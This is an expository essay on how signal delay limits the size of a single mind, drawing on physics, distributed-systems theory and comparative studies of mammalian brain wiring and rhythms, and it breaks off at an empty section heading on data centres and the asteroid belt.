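# How signal delay limits the size of a single mind

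## The argument from signal delay

Signal delay, or latency, is the time between sending a signal and its arrival. Every physical system that processes information has some delay, because its parts are separated and no signal travels faster than light. In a pocket calculator the delay is too short to matter. Light would need about 40 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and an ordinary processor performs tens of millions of basic steps in that time.

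Several writers on the far future of computing have concluded that signal delay limits how large a single mind can grow. They argue that beyond some size, a thinking system must think more slowly, do more of its work in separate parts, or stop being one mind. The discussion goes back to the early 1990s, when members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, talked about "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed the physical limits on such machines, including delay. Keith Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, drew a much harsher conclusion from the same physics. The question is still open. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), on computers that would draw their power from black holes, treats delay as a central obstacle to running such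 a machine as one intelligence rather than a loose federation.

"Mind" in this literature is a loose word for any system that takes in information, works on it and acts as a whole. (Whether delay could also divide a consciousness is a separate question.)

### From the speed of light to waiting parts

The argument has four steps.

1. Signals have a top speed. In a vacuum it is about 300,000 km per second, and in most materials it is lower.
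2. A larger system has longer paths between its parts. In a sphere of radius R the longest straight path is 2R, so a signal at light speed c needs up to 2R/c to cross.
3. The parts do not slow down just because there are more of them. A transistor in a planet-sized machine can switch as fast as one in a telephone, so a longer delay amounts to more of the transistor's own steps.
4. A part that needs news from the far side before it can take its next step therefore spends more of its time waiting.

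Clever placement of the parts reduces delay less than one might hope. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives the average distance between two random points in the sphere as 36R/35, a little over half the diameter. Doubling the radius therefore doubles both the typical delay and the longest one.

Readers often challenge step 1. Several commenters on Henson's article proposed sending signals by quantum entanglement, the correlation between particles that persists at any distance. Entanglement can't carry a signal, as Howard Landman explained in reply, because measuring one particle of a pair doesn't change the statistics of the other, so the person holding the other particle learns nothing. Wormholes would work, and Sandberg discusses them, but nobody knows whether they can exist.

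A signal's speed depends on what carries it. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, puts electric cables at 50 to 99 per cent of light speed and optical fibre at about 70 per cent. The axon figure below is a round number for fast nerve fibres (thin ones are much slower). The chip figure, a tenth of light speed, is an assumption from the blog post.

| Medium | Signal speed | Distance in a millisecond | Distance in a nanosecond |
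|---|---|---|---|
| Fast axon | about 100 m/s | 10 cm | 0.1 micrometres |
| Wiring on a chip | about 30,000 km/s | 30 km | 3 cm |
| Electric cable | 150,000 to 297,000 km/s | 150 to 297 km | 15 to 30 cm |
| Optical fibre | about 200,000 km/s | 200 km | 20 cm |
| Vacuum | about 300,000 km/s | 300 km | 30 cm |

Light in a vacuum travels three million times faster than a signal in an axon, but only 1.5 times faster than a signal in optical fibre. Replacing fibre with better cables could therefore speed signals up by at most a factor of 1.5.

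### Why more wires do not help

When two halves of a machine communicate too slowly, engineers usually add links. This raises the bandwidth, the amount of data the connection carries per second, but does not reduce the delay set by distance.

A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of optical fibre. If the fibre carries a billion bits per second, transmitting a one-kilobyte message adds 8 microseconds, so a hundredfold increase in bandwidth would save less than 8 microseconds out of roughly 5,008. A terabyte takes more than two hours over the same fibre, and the same increase would cut that to 80 seconds, with the 5-millisecond delay negligible in both cases. More bandwidth therefore speeds up bulk transfers but does little for short messages that hold up the next step, because most of their delay is latency.

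Sandberg quotes the network engineer David Clark, who said that money can cure bandwidth problems but that latency problems "are harder because the speed of light is fixed." Sandberg wrote in 2018 that transmission had essentially reached its physical speed limit, while the bandwidth available to internet users was still growing by about 50 per cent a year.

Signal delay is now a problem for computer designers within a single machine room. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) observes that supercomputer networks, built largely for training, favoured bandwidth over latency. It argues that latency should take priority for running language models, which involves sending many small messages across a big network. The paper also notes that a larger system puts more switches between sender and receiver, and each switch adds delay on top of the signal's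 travel time. The figures in the table are therefore minimums, and delays in real machines are longer.

### The delay ratio

A delay of one millisecond is long for a transistor and short for a person. To compare systems of different kinds one has to divide the delay by the speed of the parts, and Sandberg does so with a single number:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The length is the size of the system, and the cycle time is the time a part needs for one basic step, such as a transistor switching or a neuron firing. Length divided by speed is the delay, so S (the delay ratio) is the number of local steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. At S = 0.01 the delay has little effect on the parts, while at S = 1,000,000 a part could take a million steps before a signal arrived from the other side.

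For a human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 m, a signal speed of 100 m/s and a cycle time of 1 ms. This gives S = 0.1 / (100 × 0.001) = 1, so a signal crosses the brain in about the time a neuron needs to fire.

The 1999 paper puts S at 0.01 to 0.001 for a microprocessor and adds that the problem is growing. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a higher figure of about 0.3, based on a one-nanosecond cycle and a signal that takes about 0.3 nanoseconds to travel 9 mm at a tenth of light speed. *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018) reports that a signal can no longer cross a chip within one clock period, which puts S above 1. It estimates that crossing a stadium-sized supercomputer takes several hundred cycles. Chips did not grow by nearly as large a factor as S did, and the increase came from faster clocks, which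 raise S just as longer wires do.

In *Revising the classic computing paradigm and its technological implementations* (2020), Végh defines a ratio very similar to this one, transfer time over processing time, and traces the habit of ignoring it to John von Neumann's design for the EDVAC, an early electronic computer. Neighbouring vacuum tubes in that machine were about 30 cm apart, and a signal travelled between them in about a thousandth of the time a tube took to operate. Von Neumann could therefore ignore the delay, but on Végh's reading he justified doing so only for vacuum tubes.

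### A limit on the radius

The ratio becomes a size limit once somebody decides how large an S is tolerable. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* asks what happens if S has to stay close to 1, so that a signal can cross the whole system within one cycle. With signals at light speed, the crossing time 2R/c must not exceed the cycle time t:

2R/c ≤ t, and therefore R ≤ ct/2

If the sender also needs an answer within the cycle, the signal has to travel both ways and the limit halves to ct/4.

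For a cycle of one nanosecond, ct/2 is 15 cm, so a machine with a gigahertz clock that keeps all its parts in step at light speed could be about as big as a beach ball. For a femtosecond, a millionth of that, the radius is about 0.15 micrometres. Run the other way, the formula gives the fastest cycle that a given size allows: a sphere of 6,000 km radius, slightly smaller than the Earth, needs t = 0.04 s, or 25 cycles per second. (Anyone who looks up the 2018 paper will find the corresponding distance printed as t/c. That is a slip for ct, as the paper's own example of a foot per nanosecond makes clear.)

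The radius is proportional to the cycle time, so the volume is proportional to the cube of the cycle time. If the parts run ten times faster, the mind has to fit in a thousandth of the volume.

The post applies the same reasoning to the parts. A transistor of radius r also has to act as one element, so its cycle cannot be shorter than about r/c. With that minimum as t, R ≤ ct/2 limits the radius of the whole system to at most about r/2, which leaves no room for a second element. A machine can therefore keep many parts in step only if each part runs far slower than its own light-speed limit allows.

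A designer may or may not need S = 1. The post notes that larger systems are possible, though their latency is long compared with local processing, and gives the World Wide Web as an example.

### What gives way

A system that grows past the limit can cope by slowing down. Every part waits for information from all the others before the system takes its next step. The system remains unified, in that it acts on one shared, current body of information, but it has fewer thoughts per second. According to Sandberg, a software mind whose processes are too far apart would have to slow its subjective time to stay synchronized.

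A designer can also make the system modular, so that each part does most of its work internally and exchanges little with the rest. Sandberg favours this and conjectures that several layers of modules, fast at the bottom and slow at the top, could support much larger minds that keep their high-level unity. Alternatively, the parts can act on whatever information they have, each with its own model of the world, but then the system no longer acts as one.

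Computer scientists have worked out the exchange rate between waiting and disagreeing, for databases whose copies sit in different places. Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, derive for the worst case

A = max(L − C, O)

Here A is how long a part must hold back its answer to a request, L is the latency from another part (including clock errors and computing time), C is how long the designers let the two copies disagree, and O is the time the part needs to deal with its own earlier updates. For two points on opposite sides of the 6,000 km sphere, L is 40 ms. If O is zero, each answer must wait 40 ms when the copies may never disagree, 10 ms when they may disagree for 30 ms, and not at all when they may disagree for 40 ms. The formula does not cover modularity, since information that only one part ever uses causes neither this delay nor disagreement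 between copies.

There are also more options between one mind and many than the three responses suggest. Kleppmann's *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) collects the proven lower bounds. If all parts must agree on a single order of events, the time to write a value plus the time to read one is at least the network delay (a result by Lipton and a different Sandberg). A designer can make reads instant and writes slow, or the reverse, but cannot make both instant. If the system only has to ensure that nobody sees an effect before its cause, neither reads nor writes have to wait for the network. Lee and colleagues illustrate why this weaker rule is still useful. Sally posts that her son is missing, then that he has turned up, and Joe replies that this is good news. A reader who receives Joe's reply before Sally's second message will think Joe is glad the boy is missing. A system that follows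 the rule prevents this misunderstanding, even though its parts are constantly out of date with one another. These theorems are about shared variables, and a mind may not store its beliefs that way, but they show that "one current picture" and "no common picture" are not the only options.

Henson writes that large collections of computing nodes would think more slowly because a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. This is the strong form of the argument, which holds that outdated information alone destroys a mind's unity.

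Taken literally, Henson's argument would rule out human minds too. "Current" has no single meaning for two events far enough apart. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message posted in London and another posted in Singapore 10 ms later by the clock. Light takes more than 30 ms to travel between the cities, so by special relativity which message came first depends on the observer's motion. No system that extends through space can have up-to-date information about all its parts. Even in a human head, each side's information about the other is at least a millisecond old. Henson would therefore need to specify how old this information can be before a system stops being a single mind, but he gives no figure.

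Henson does give a limit for conversation. If people ran as software a million times faster than now, and tolerated a round trip of two subjective seconds, they would have to live within 300 m of one another. That figure is right, but some of his others are wrong. He puts the subjective round trip to a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit at 2,169 years, but the real round trip takes about 2,000 seconds, and a million times that is about 63 years. The 300 m limit also applies to a community whose members want to chat, not to a single mind. Henson has since become less sure. In a January 2024 message, quoted in full in *Upload/Download* (Resch, 2024), he reposts the article and says "things might go differently", citing observations of Tabby's Star, which dims irregularly.

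### Two clocks

Sandberg describes the time in the denominator of S as one clock cycle "or other characteristic transition", which leaves a choice, because a thinking system has more than one such time. One is the cycle time of its fastest parts. Another is its integration time, which is how long the whole system needs to combine information from all its parts into one result, or loosely, to have one thought.

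Writers disagree about the timescale on which even the parts of the brain operate. Sandberg uses 1 ms in 1999. In his blog post, he says neurons fire up to 100 times a second, or once every 10 ms, and combines this with delays of a few to 100 ms to get a ratio anywhere from 0.1 to 10. Henson infers 5 ms from reaction times. These differences are small compared with the gap between any of these figures and the timescale of the brain as a whole, which Sandberg says acts on "a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds". On that timescale, the 1 ms crossing gives an S of 0.01 or less.

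Sandberg uses both clocks. He uses the neuron's clock to get S = 1 for the brain, and the whole mind's clock to claim that a human-like software mind running at normal speed could extend to 30,000 km before delay began to slow it, since light travels that far in a tenth of a second. With the neuron's millisecond, the limit would have been 300 km. The choice of clock changes the permitted length by a factor of 100 and the permitted volume by a factor of a million. For the 6,000 km sphere, S is 40 million when measured against nanosecond transistors and below 1 when measured against a human thought. Shainline, in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018), uses the slow clock when suggesting that a network as large as the Earth could share oscillations near one per second.

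The two clocks answer different questions, so neither is the correct one. S against the fastest part measures how much a part could do while it waits, and a high value is a loss only if the part has nothing useful to do. S against the integration time measures whether the whole can keep up a given pace, but that pace has to come from outside the system. A mind that slows down as it grows has a longer integration time, and it can never integrate faster than its signals arrive. Measured against its actual integration time, S would therefore never rise much above 1, and a mind of any size would pass the test. Sandberg avoids this by applying the limit only to minds that want to deal with their surroundings at a certain rate.

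Rivals can also determine how quickly a mind must respond. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond, and that a competing agent has to predict what the others will do before they do it. A large mind may therefore be unified and still lose because it is too slow. Takahashi finds that if such an agent placed copies of itself in distant locations and let them act independently, the copies would face the same tradeoff between staying in agreement and responding quickly.

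The 30,000 km figure also depends on one crossing being enough for one thought. If a thought takes ten exchanges, each of which must finish before the next can begin, ten crossings have to fit into the same tenth of a second and the limit drops to 3,000 km. Takahashi attributes the brain's response time of about 100 ms to its size and the speed of its nerves, yet at 100 m/s a single crossing takes only 1 ms. The rest must come from slower fibres, repeated exchanges, or work inside the neurons.

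## The mammalian brain

Mammalian brains vary greatly in size but share much the same cell types and layout. They are the only minds in which researchers can measure the effects of increasing size. *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013) puts the range of brain volumes at 17,000-fold. This corresponds to a roughly 26-fold range in length, so if signals travelled at the same speed in every brain, delays would be about 26 times as long in the largest as in the smallest. Large brains do have some faster fibres, but these take up more space, which limits how many a brain can hold.

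### What a faster axon costs

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses along a thin fibre called an axon. A pulse advances as current inside the fibre charges the next stretch of membrane until that stretch fires too. A thicker axon offers the current less resistance, so the current charges a longer stretch in the same time. Many axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulator with small gaps. Myelin reduces leakage and the charge the membrane needs, so the membrane has to fire only at the gaps. In a myelinated axon, the pulse's speed rises roughly in proportion to the axon's thickness.

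*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) measured myelinated axons from three human brains under an electron microscope. Excluding the myelin, their diameters ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres. If speed is proportional to diameter, the thickest axon is more than 50 times as fast as the thinnest, but its cross-section is about 3,000 times as large. Thick axons and thick myelin also use much more energy, even when the fibre carries no signals, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*.

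Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, and every signal must still arrive in the same time. A long axon runs twice as far, so its signal must travel twice as fast, which requires an axon twice as thick. Doubling the thickness quadruples the cross-section, so with twice the length, the axon takes up eight times the volume.

The whole brain has also grown eightfold, so if the number of long axons stayed fixed, they would fill the same share of it as before, and a brain could grow indefinitely without longer delays. But larger brains usually have more neurons. If the number of long axons also rose eightfold, they would need 64 times their old volume in a brain only eight times as large. At constant delay, the share of white matter (tissue made up mostly of long axons and pale because of their myelin) therefore rises only if the number of long axons grows.

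### How long a signal takes to cross

Earlier measurements showed that most fibres in the human corpus callosum, the thick bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, are less than a micrometre thick. Drawing on these measurements, Ringo and colleagues (1994) concluded in *Time is of the essence* that a signal in an average-sized myelinated fibre takes over 25 ms to cross between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head. Sandberg's round figures gave 1 ms for crossing a brain. If a neuron's cycle is still taken to be 1 ms, the delay ratio for the average callosal fibre is therefore about 25 rather than 1.

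Axons get thicker in larger brains, but unevenly. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, compared animals from shrews to whales and found that white matter shifts from thin unmyelinated axons to thicker myelinated ones as brains get larger. Average axon thickness increases only weakly with brain volume, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* attributes most of the increase to the thickest 5 per cent of axons.

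Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, used electron microscopy to measure callosal axons in primates whose brain masses varied by a factor of 97. They used the axon diameters to estimate how long a signal takes to cross the brain. Depending on the species, the estimated time was 11 to 38 ms for axons of median thickness and 3 to 9 ms for those at the 95th percentile.

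A factor of 97 in mass is a factor of about 4.6 in length. With axons of unchanged thickness, the delay should therefore be about 4.6 times as long in the largest brain as in the smallest. The estimates differ by at most a factor of 3 for the fast axons and 3.5 for the median ones. Thicker axons thus make up for some of the extra distance, and Phillips and colleagues conclude that in neither group do they make up for all of it. (In milliseconds the fast axons look far steadier than the median ones. In proportion, the difference is small.)

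In our own lineage, axons may have stopped thickening to compensate for longer paths. Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates*, found that callosal axons are slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, because chimpanzees have more large ones. But they found that the axons are no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. The human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so its paths are about 40 per cent longer, and its delays should be longer by about as much.

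### Specialised hemispheres

Ringo and colleagues argued that these delays explain why the left and right halves of the brain do different work. They reasoned that a task that is both urgent and finely detailed has to move more information than the few thick fibres can carry, so it has to use the average ones too. A single crossing at 25 ms may be tolerable, but many computations need the parts to exchange signals repeatedly before reaching a result, and ten crossings would take a quarter of a second. A network inside one hemisphere has shorter paths and can finish sooner.

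Natural selection should therefore gather the machinery for each such task on one side. Tasks that share machinery would end up on the same side, and the hemispheres would specialise. The paper offers this as a conjecture and predicts from it that animals with very large brains, such as elephants and whales, have strongly specialised hemispheres.

Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested the general form of this prediction using published data on paw and hand preference in 28 species, from mice to humans. They registered their hypotheses before they began. If delay drives specialisation, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals with no preferred side, more left-sided individuals and more right-sided individuals. The team tested each prediction against brain mass and, for 17 of the species, against the number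 of neurons.

Species with larger brains, and species with more neurons, had more right-sided individuals, so two of the six predictions held. These species also had fewer left-sided individuals, though the team had predicted more. The share of animals with no preference averaged about 30 per cent and was not significantly related to brain size (p = 0.53).

A score of two out of six overstates the support for the conjecture. Brain mass and neuron number correlate at 0.989 in this sample, so the two successes are effectively one result. That result concerns which side animals prefer, which the conjecture does not predict. Its clear prediction was about the animals with no preference, and that prediction failed. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social life might explain the shift to the right, since animals that coordinate with one another may benefit from sharing a preferred side.

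Still, the test is weak. Reaching for food may not be the kind of detailed, urgent computation that Ringo's team had in mind. Primates make up a large part of the sample, and several of the other species are marsupials, which have no corpus callosum and connect their hemispheres through a different bundle of fibers. The largest brain in the sample was human, so the prediction about elephants and whales remained untested.

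Brain wiring fits the conjecture better than paw preference does. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) compared 14 primate species using magnetic resonance imaging, including a form that traces fibre bundles from the movement of water. They divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and compared each region's connections with those of its mirror image on the other side. The connections differed more between the two sides in species with larger brains. In humans, Karolis and colleagues (2019), in *The architecture of functional lateralisation and its relationship to callosal connectivity*, found weaker connections through the corpus callosum in regions whose functions depend mainly on one hemisphere. They found no support for the rival idea that the hemispheres specialise by inhibiting each other through the callosum, which would require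 stronger connections in those regions.

Neither study measured delay, and a shortage of callosal fibres would give the same results even if signals crossed them instantly. To distinguish delay from a fibre shortage, researchers would need to know whether the functions that specialise as brains grow are the time-critical ones. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* reports that no comprehensive comparison of functional specialisation across primates had yet been made, because suitable data were lacking.

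### Elephants and whales

The clearest measurements of signal delay in very large animals come from their legs. *BIGGER ISN'T ALWAYS BETTER*, a commentary on a study of nerve speed and body size, reports that signals travel at about 70 m/s on average in an elephant's nerves and 42 m/s in a shrew's. Across the species in that study, speed rises with body mass to the power of 0.04, so an animal a million times heavier has nerves only about 1.7 times as fast. An elephant's leg is about 100 times as long as a shrew's, and the delay is about 50 times as long according to the commentary, or 60 times as long if calculated from the two speeds it quotes.

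Space also limits signal speed in nerves. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few fast axons or many slow ones, and an animal with only a few axons would have coarser sensation and muscle control.

Local control is a way around signal delay. The Scientist's *How is information transmitted in large animals* quotes a researcher named Smith, who suggests that very large animals may rely on central pattern generators, nerve circuits outside the brain that can produce rhythmic movement on their own. Biologists have observed these circuits in the spinal cords of animals from mice to turtles, but not in whales, for which samples are scarce. If whales have them, a whale's tail could keep its rhythm without a signal from the brain for each stroke, which would be a modular solution to delay in movement but not in thought.

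Distances inside the skull grow much less. A sperm whale's brain, the largest of any living animal, weighs about 8 kg, against roughly 1.4 kg for a human's, so it is about 1.8 times as long. With axons of human thickness, the 25 ms crossing would take about 45 ms, and less if the whale's axons are thicker. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from brain weight. If it is roughly right, no living mammal shows what happens when a brain's delays are ten times as long as ours.

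### Rhythms that keep their pace

Buzsáki and colleagues think that most of the brain has not slowed down as it has grown. Their evidence is the brain's rhythms, the regular rises and falls in the joint activity of many neurons. Each cycle has a window in which neurons respond readily to input. A signal that arrives too late misses its chance to combine with the others, so a rhythm can coordinate distant regions only if their signals arrive within the window. As the brain grows, either the window must widen, which slows the brain's work, or signals must travel faster.

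According to Buzsáki and colleagues, the windows have stayed much the same across mammals. Every rhythm that researchers had recorded in the human brain also appears in the other mammals they had studied, usually at a similar frequency. Nervous systems can change a rhythm when an animal needs a different one. Breathing, for example, ranges from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 a minute in mice. Buzsáki's group therefore infers that mammals need brain rhythms to stay at the same pace, and proposes that thick, fast axons on the long routes make this possible.

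In deep sleep, slow waves of activity travel from the front of the human brain towards the back at 1.2 to 7 m/s, while in rats they move at 0.02 to 0.1 m/s. The waves in the two hemispheres normally keep in step, evidently because the long fibres of the corpus callosum connect them. In mice born without a corpus callosum, and in cats after surgeons have cut it, the waves in each hemisphere run largely independently.

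The waves travel 60 to 70 times as fast in humans as in rats, but a human brain is only about ten times as long, so something besides the greater distance must have contributed to the difference in speed.

A steady frequency is also weaker evidence about delay than it looks. Small local circuits generate the fast gamma rhythm, and circuits in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, generate the bursts known as sleep spindles. The same cells with the same chemistry should produce roughly the same frequency in a brain of any size, however long signals take to travel between distant areas. Buzsáki and colleagues accept this for the spindles, but say it is harder to explain how distant areas coordinate them.

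Even coordination doesn't strictly require fast axons. In simulations, groups of neurons synchronized despite slow connections, as long as at least three groups with similar natural frequencies drove one another. This synchrony may help a large brain stay unified, but two regions can oscillate in perfect step while each is working from information about the other that is 25 ms old.

The theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, is slower in mammals with larger brains. Buzsáki and colleagues give 6 to 10 cycles per second for rodents, 4 to 6 for carnivores and 1 to 4 for humans. They suggest this may be because the hippocampus works as a single module whose neurons connect widely across the whole structure, so growth lengthens nearly all of its connections. The neocortex, the large folded sheet that covers the brain, consists of many modules and can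 keep most of its connections short, which may explain why it kept its pace as it grew.

The proposed link between brain size and rhythm frequency is speculative. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* reports a human memory rhythm of about 2 cycles per second, and gives the theta range as roughly 5 to 12 in mice and rats and 3 to 7 in bats, rabbits, cats and primates. Most bats have smaller brains than rats but a lower theta range, so size can't be the only thing that sets the frequency.

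### Delay or the cost of wiring

Large brains are more modular than small ones. Ardesch and colleagues found that direct connections link 52 per cent of the possible pairs of regions within a hemisphere in the Senegal galago, a small primate with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres. In the great apes, humans included, the figure is between 31 and 37 per cent. Connections spanning less than a fifth of the brain's length make up 36 per cent of the total in the galago, 41 per cent in chimpanzees and 60 per cent in humans. In larger brains a signal also has to pass through more regions, and a region's neighbours are more likely to be connected to one another.

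(The method can miss real fibres and draw false ones, and for several species the team had a single brain.)

Delay would explain this pattern, since signals cross short connections quickly. But short connections also take up less space and use less energy, and a shortage of space would lead to much the same brain. The growth of the white matter gives some indication of whether delay or space matters more.

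Suppose the grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and their local wiring, grows eightfold. The first three rows below extend the earlier example of a brain that doubles in length, and the last two use measured growth.

| Case | Growth of the white matter |
|---|---|
| Same number of long axons, delay unchanged | 8 times |
| Eight times as many, thickness unchanged | 16 times |
| Eight times as many, delay unchanged | 64 times |
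| Measured across mammals | about 16 times |
| Measured across 14 primates | about 10 times |

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, report that white matter in mammals grows roughly as grey matter to the power of 4/3, so eight times the grey matter comes with about 16 times the white matter. They subtract a small correction for the thickness of the cortex. They derive the law without using signal delay, by assuming that the cortex is locally the same in all species and that long fibres take up as little room as possible.

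The primate figure comes from Ardesch and colleagues, who found an exponent of 1.10. Even 1.21, the top of their confidence interval, gives growth of only about 12 times. That is too little for the number of long axons to grow as fast as the grey matter, even if the axons get no thicker. A large primate brain would therefore need fewer long connections relative to its grey matter, even if signals were instantaneous.

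The corpus callosum is smaller relative to the cortex in primates with larger brains. Galagos have one square centimetre of callosal cross-section for every 90 square centimetres of cortex, chimpanzees have one for every 132, and humans have one for every 211. If the fibres are also thicker, fewer of them fit in each square centimetre.

Primates may be unusual in how little space they add for long-range wiring as they gain cortical neurons. Rodents seem to add far more. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, counted cells in rodent brains and estimated the total length of the axons from the number of non-neuronal cells in the white matter, some of which make myelin. A rodent cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 100 times as much white matter, and its average axon has twice the cross-section.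 For primates, the corresponding estimate of axon thickening doesn't differ significantly from zero. Herculano-Houzel and others also found that a smaller fraction of cortical neurons send an axon into the white matter in larger primate brains. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* discusses this result.

*Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* found, however, that the longest axons in the human brain are on average thicker and better myelinated than the short ones. If only space mattered, the longest axons should be the thinnest, because each extra micrometre of thickness adds more volume to a long axon than to a short one. Only a need for speed readily explains why they are thicker. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, argue that speed also explains why the brain keeps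 its white matter separate. They compared possible layouts for a highly connected brain and looked for the one with the shortest delays. Thick axons running through the grey matter would push neighbouring neurons apart and lengthen the local connections, so it is better to route them elsewhere.

The space that wiring takes up therefore probably accounts for most of the modularity of large brains, at least among primates. Delay seems to have had more influence on which connections are thick, how they are arranged, and possibly which tasks stay within one hemisphere. None of these studies gives a percentage for either cause, and an exact division may not be possible, because most of the delay in a brain results from the shortage of space. A signal takes over 25 ms to cross between the hemispheres along an average callosal fibre, which is less than a micrometre thick. It would take about 3 ms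 if the fibre were nine micrometres thick, the thickest that Liewald's team found. But each fibre would then need about 80 times the cross-section, and the brain would have to be larger, which would lengthen the paths.

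## A brain that signals by light

In a brain, a faster signal needs a thicker fibre, and thick fibres take up room. Light travels about as fast through a thin optical fibre as through a thick one, and more than a million times faster than a signal in the fastest axon. A machine that signals by light could therefore be far larger than any brain and still bring its information together as quickly as a brain does. The faster the machine thinks, however, the smaller it has to be, and if all its parts must stay synchronised at the clock speed of a modern processor, the size advantage disappears.

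### Bostrom's comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how large a system can be if a signal must get from any part to any other and back within 10 ms. That leaves 5 ms each way. For a brain with axons that carry signals at 120 m/s, the arithmetic is

120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

A sphere 0.6 m across has a volume of π/6 × 0.6³, or about 0.11 cubic metres, which is Bostrom's figure. For a machine that signals at the speed of light, it is

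300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

A sphere of that width has a volume of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷, about a third as much. His figure fits a sphere some 1,050 km across and a signal at 70 per cent of light speed, roughly the speed in optical fibre, although the passage itself quotes the full speed of light. The discrepancy hardly matters, since both spheres are about the size of a dwarf planet. (Anyone who looks up the passage in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints it, will find the volumes as "0.113" and "6.1×10173". The letter m has dropped out of "m³".)

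The limit for the brain is too generous because it assumes a signal speed of 120 m/s, which only the fastest axons reach. At 2 m/s, a typical speed within the cortex, a signal covers one centimetre in 5 ms, and only a brain about the size of a mouse's would pass. The limit is also too strict, because the human brain works as one mind even though a round trip between its temporal lobes along average fibres takes over 50 ms, too long to pass the test.

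Changing the round-trip time to one second would change both volumes but not the ratio between them, which is the cube of the ratio between the signal speeds.

But the comparison gives the brain and the machine the same amount of time, and Bostrom also lists faster parts as one of the machine's advantages. He puts a neuron's peak rate at 200 Hz and a microprocessor's at about 2 GHz. In 5 ms a neuron can fire once, while the processor runs through ten million cycles. Suppose instead that a signal has to cross each system within one cycle of its parts, so that the delay ratio is 1. The brain can then be 120/200 = 0.6 m long, and the machine 300,000,000/2,000,000,000 = 0.15 m. The machine's signals are 2.5 million times faster than the brain's, but its clock is ten million times faster, so it can be only a quarter as long. Bostrom lists speed and size as separate advantages, but a machine can't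 have both in full if signals must cross it within one cycle.

### How many neurons can share a rhythm

In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, Jeffrey Shainline, then a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ties the size limit to the brain's rhythms. In his account, small groups of neurons combine information through fast rhythms, and large regions do so through slow ones.

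Suppose one neuron fires and a second fires a moment later. The first can have helped to trigger the second only if its signal arrived in the meantime. In a rhythm of f cycles per second, the signal has one cycle, or 1/f seconds, to get there. If it travels at speed v, the distance d between the neurons must satisfy

d ≤ v/f

Shainline calls the neurons within this reach the neuronal pool. If each neuron is w wide, a row of them across the pool contains v/(wf) neurons, and a pool in n dimensions contains

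N = (v/wf)ⁿ

N is the number of neurons that could join the rhythm. How many join at a given moment depends on the wiring and on what the network is doing.

Shainline considers two objections to the first formula. One is that synchrony may require a reply from the second neuron, which would halve the permitted distance. The other is that the second neuron could synchronize with a steady train of pulses from the first at any distance. He rejects this second objection because the pulses would arrive more than a cycle late, and a neuron synchronized to outdated signals contributes little to combining information.

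He then checks the second formula against the human cortex. Unfolded, the cortex is a sheet of 0.095 square metres, so he sets n = 2. It has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons, which gives each one a square 2.4 micrometres wide. For the speed he takes 2 m/s, and for the rhythm 6 Hz, the middle of the theta band, which many neuroscientists think helps to integrate information across the cortex. The result is

N = (2 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 6))² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰

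This is within about 20 per cent of the real number, but the match depends on the rhythm chosen. Shainline defines the theta band as 4 to 8 Hz, and over that range the prediction falls from 4.3 × 10¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10¹⁰ neurons. At 40 Hz, in the gamma band, it is about 4 × 10⁸, less than 3 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. This doesn't refute the formula, since Shainline expects fast rhythms to stay local, but getting the right number from it requires knowing beforehand which rhythm spans the whole cortex.

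The neuron count also doesn't affect the check, because Shainline calculates w from the count, and the count then cancels out. The check therefore compares only two lengths, the 33 cm that signals reach in one theta cycle and the 31 cm side of a square sheet with the area of the cortex.

In a real brain, however, signals take short cuts through the white matter instead of travelling along the unfolded sheet, often at more than 2 m/s. The 25 ms crossing between the temporal lobes takes about a seventh of a 6 Hz theta cycle. Shainline (2020), in *Optoelectronic Intelligence*, suggests that slow axons may set the maximum size of the brain, because signals could not cross a larger one within a theta cycle. Based on the 25 ms figure, the human brain is well below that maximum, and sperm whales have brains nearly twice as long.

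### From a data centre to the asteroid belt

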